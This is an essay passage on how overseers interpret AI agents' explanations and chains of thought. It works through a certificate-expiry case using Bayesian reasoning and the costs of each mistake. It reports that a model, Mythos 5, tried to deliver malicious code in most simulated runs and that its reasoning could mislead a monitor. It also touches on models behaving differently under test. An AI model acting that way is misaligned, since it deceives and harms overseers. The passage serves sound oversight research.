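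Emmons and colleagues chose difficult problems because a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them, but fewer problems now require this. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for models it had tested before. For problems easier than those 40-minute ones, a complete chain of thought is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

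Emmons and colleagues advise against training models on their scores, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A model trained for coverage could learn to satisfy the grader by adding steps it never used.

### One explanation for several purposes

The engineer often has a single log entry and little time, so completing the entry in five ways may seem pedantic. It may also seem risky, because an overseer with several completions can pick the one that suits her. For example, she might excuse the agent because of what it believed when she should be checking whether it was right.

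She can avoid this by recording each attribution separately, with its purpose. The attributions don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Suppose the agent turns out to have a stale date and the server has no renewal job.

| Purpose | Premise she records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the conclusion | A job will renew the certificate | False, so she renews it |
| Predicting the agent | It is December 2025 | The agent will neglect other certificates that expired in 2026 |
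| Diagnosing the fault | The agent's year is 2025 and the real one is 2026 | The agent needs a clock |
| Approving the agent's plan | None that it didn't state | She refuses |
| Rewarding the explanation | What its readers know, including the date | A low mark |

Keeping such a record takes a few minutes, so she wouldn't do it for every line of a log. It is worth doing when she is about to act on an explanation, and especially when someone else will act on her verdict. A colleague who reads only "the agent's reasoning was sound" might think it's fine to leave the certificate alone.

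If a developer rewards a model for satisfying its readers, training changes the model's explanations before the engineer sees them, and she can't learn from even a careful record what the model would otherwise have written. The developer can limit the damage by applying the reward only to explanations meant for users and not to the chain of thought, though habits learned in those explanations may carry over to the chain of thought.

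### The certificate case in numbers

To fill in the rows on prediction and diagnosis, the engineer has to decide which completion the agent holds. Suppose she initially gives the stale date a probability of 0.60, automatic renewal 0.35, and the wish to let the certificate lapse 0.05. She then asks the agent for today's date.

An agent with a stale date will probably answer 2025, but it might give the right year when asked and still act on the wrong one, so she puts the chance of a 2025 answer at 0.9. For the other two completions she puts it at 0.1, in case the agent knows the date but repeats a year it learned in training. If the agent answers 2025, Bayes' theorem gives the stale date a new probability of

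(0.60 × 0.9) ÷ (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.93

| Completion | Before the question | Chance of a 2025 answer | After a 2025 answer | After the correct date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale date | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Automatic renewal | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Wants it to lapse | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

An answer of 2025 nearly settles the question. The correct date is more awkward, because it rules out the most likely innocent error and so raises the probability of the worrying completion from 5% to 11%, even though the agent did nothing suspicious in answering a simple question truthfully.

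The probability that the stale date lost goes to the other two completions. The correct date was equally likely under both, so each grows by the same factor, 0.9 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.1, and automatic renewal remains seven times as likely as the hidden motive. Asking doesn't make her more suspicious on average. She had a 58% chance of hearing 2025 and a 42% chance of hearing the correct date, and the probability of the hidden motive, averaged over the two answers using those chances, is still 5%.

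Rephrasing the question about the date would do little to separate automatic renewal from the hidden motive. Suppose instead that she knows the server has no renewal job, and asks the agent to find the job and then do whatever the certificate needs. She estimates a 90% chance that the agent will renew the certificate if it honestly expected automatic renewal, and a 20% chance under each of the other completions.

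If the agent renews the certificate, the probability of the hidden motive falls to 3%. If it doesn't, the hidden motive rises to 31% and the stale date to 42%, and automatic renewal is at 27%. She could then use a test certificate that expired in April 2026, on a server unrelated to monitoring the agent, to distinguish the stale date from the hidden motive. She could add a reading of the agent's activations to the calculation in the same way if she had some idea of how often such readings are wrong.

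These figures all assume that her list includes the true completion. It omits the possibility that the agent thinks the server is a mock-up, and such an agent would also give the correct date. If she had assigned that possibility 10% and reduced the others in proportion, its probability would have risen to 19% once the agent gave the correct date. An overseer who assigns no probability to completions she hasn't thought of will become too confident in those on her list.

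### The cost of each mistake

The most probable completion is the best guess about what the agent believes, but it doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose that leaving a hostile agent with its permissions would cost the company 100, in thousands of pounds, and that suspending an innocent one would cost 10. If p is the probability of the hidden motive, suspension is the cheaper choice when

100 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

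which means when p is above about 9%. At 5%, before her question, she should leave the agent running. After the correct date, at 11%, she should suspend it while she investigates, although automatic renewal is still by far the likeliest explanation. She can do this without accusing the agent of anything. In her record, the premise for predicting the agent remains automatic renewal at 75%, and the suspension is a precaution against the other 11%.

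Someone who fills a gap in a dangerous agent's reasoning with a harmless premise leaves the agent free to act again. The agent may supply that premise itself. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an incident Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. People can also assume a harmless premise when an agent holds back. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. A reader who saw only that it had stopped might think it had moral objections, and would be unprepared for what it did when no obstacle stood in its way.

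An overseer who wrongly attributes a sinister premise to a misinformed agent wastes a useful system and leaves the actual fault in place. If the engineer replaces an agent that had an outdated date with another copy of the same model, the new copy will make the same mistake because the prompt still lacks the current date. Someone who blamed Claude's break-ins entirely on malice might likewise have retrained the model without checking the internet connection. False alarms also make people more likely to ignore later ones. Emmons and colleagues cite this as a reason to let a model that openly guesses on a multiple-choice question keep full marks for coverage, even though a dishonest model could exploit the exception.

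The consequences are rarely as easy to state as in the example. An agent that can only write log entries can do little harm even if it is hostile, so accepting the harmless reading carries little risk, at least for a while. If an agent controls backups or payments, even a 1% chance of a hidden motive may justify a five-minute check.

### When the premise stays undetermined

Sometimes she can't find out, because the company didn't save the agent's state or because the agent's answers fit two completions equally well. In those cases, she should leave the gap open in her record and list the remaining possibilities with rough probabilities. If she writes "the agent had a stale date", the next reader won't know that this was a guess.

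She can still make predictions without choosing a completion. After the correct date, both the stale date and the hidden motive would lead the agent to renew an unrelated certificate that expired in March 2025, but automatic renewal would not. The chance of renewal is therefore 14% plus 11%, or 25%. For a certificate that expired in April 2026, only the hidden motive would lead the agent to renew, so the chance is 11%.

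Some of the other purposes don't require her to know what the agent believed. She can check the certificate in a browser, refuse any request that depends on the missing premise, and leave the note out of the training data. She can also make repairs that help under every completion, such as renewing the certificate herself, putting the date in the prompt, and setting up an expired-certificate alert that the agent can't switch off. If possible, she should save a copy of the agent before telling it the date, because afterward she can no longer find out whether it already knew.

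Evaluators face the same uncertainty when a model misbehaves in a test after correctly stating that the situation isn't real. They could assume that it would have behaved well if it had believed the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway, partly because some models also state that they are in a simulation when people are using them for real work.
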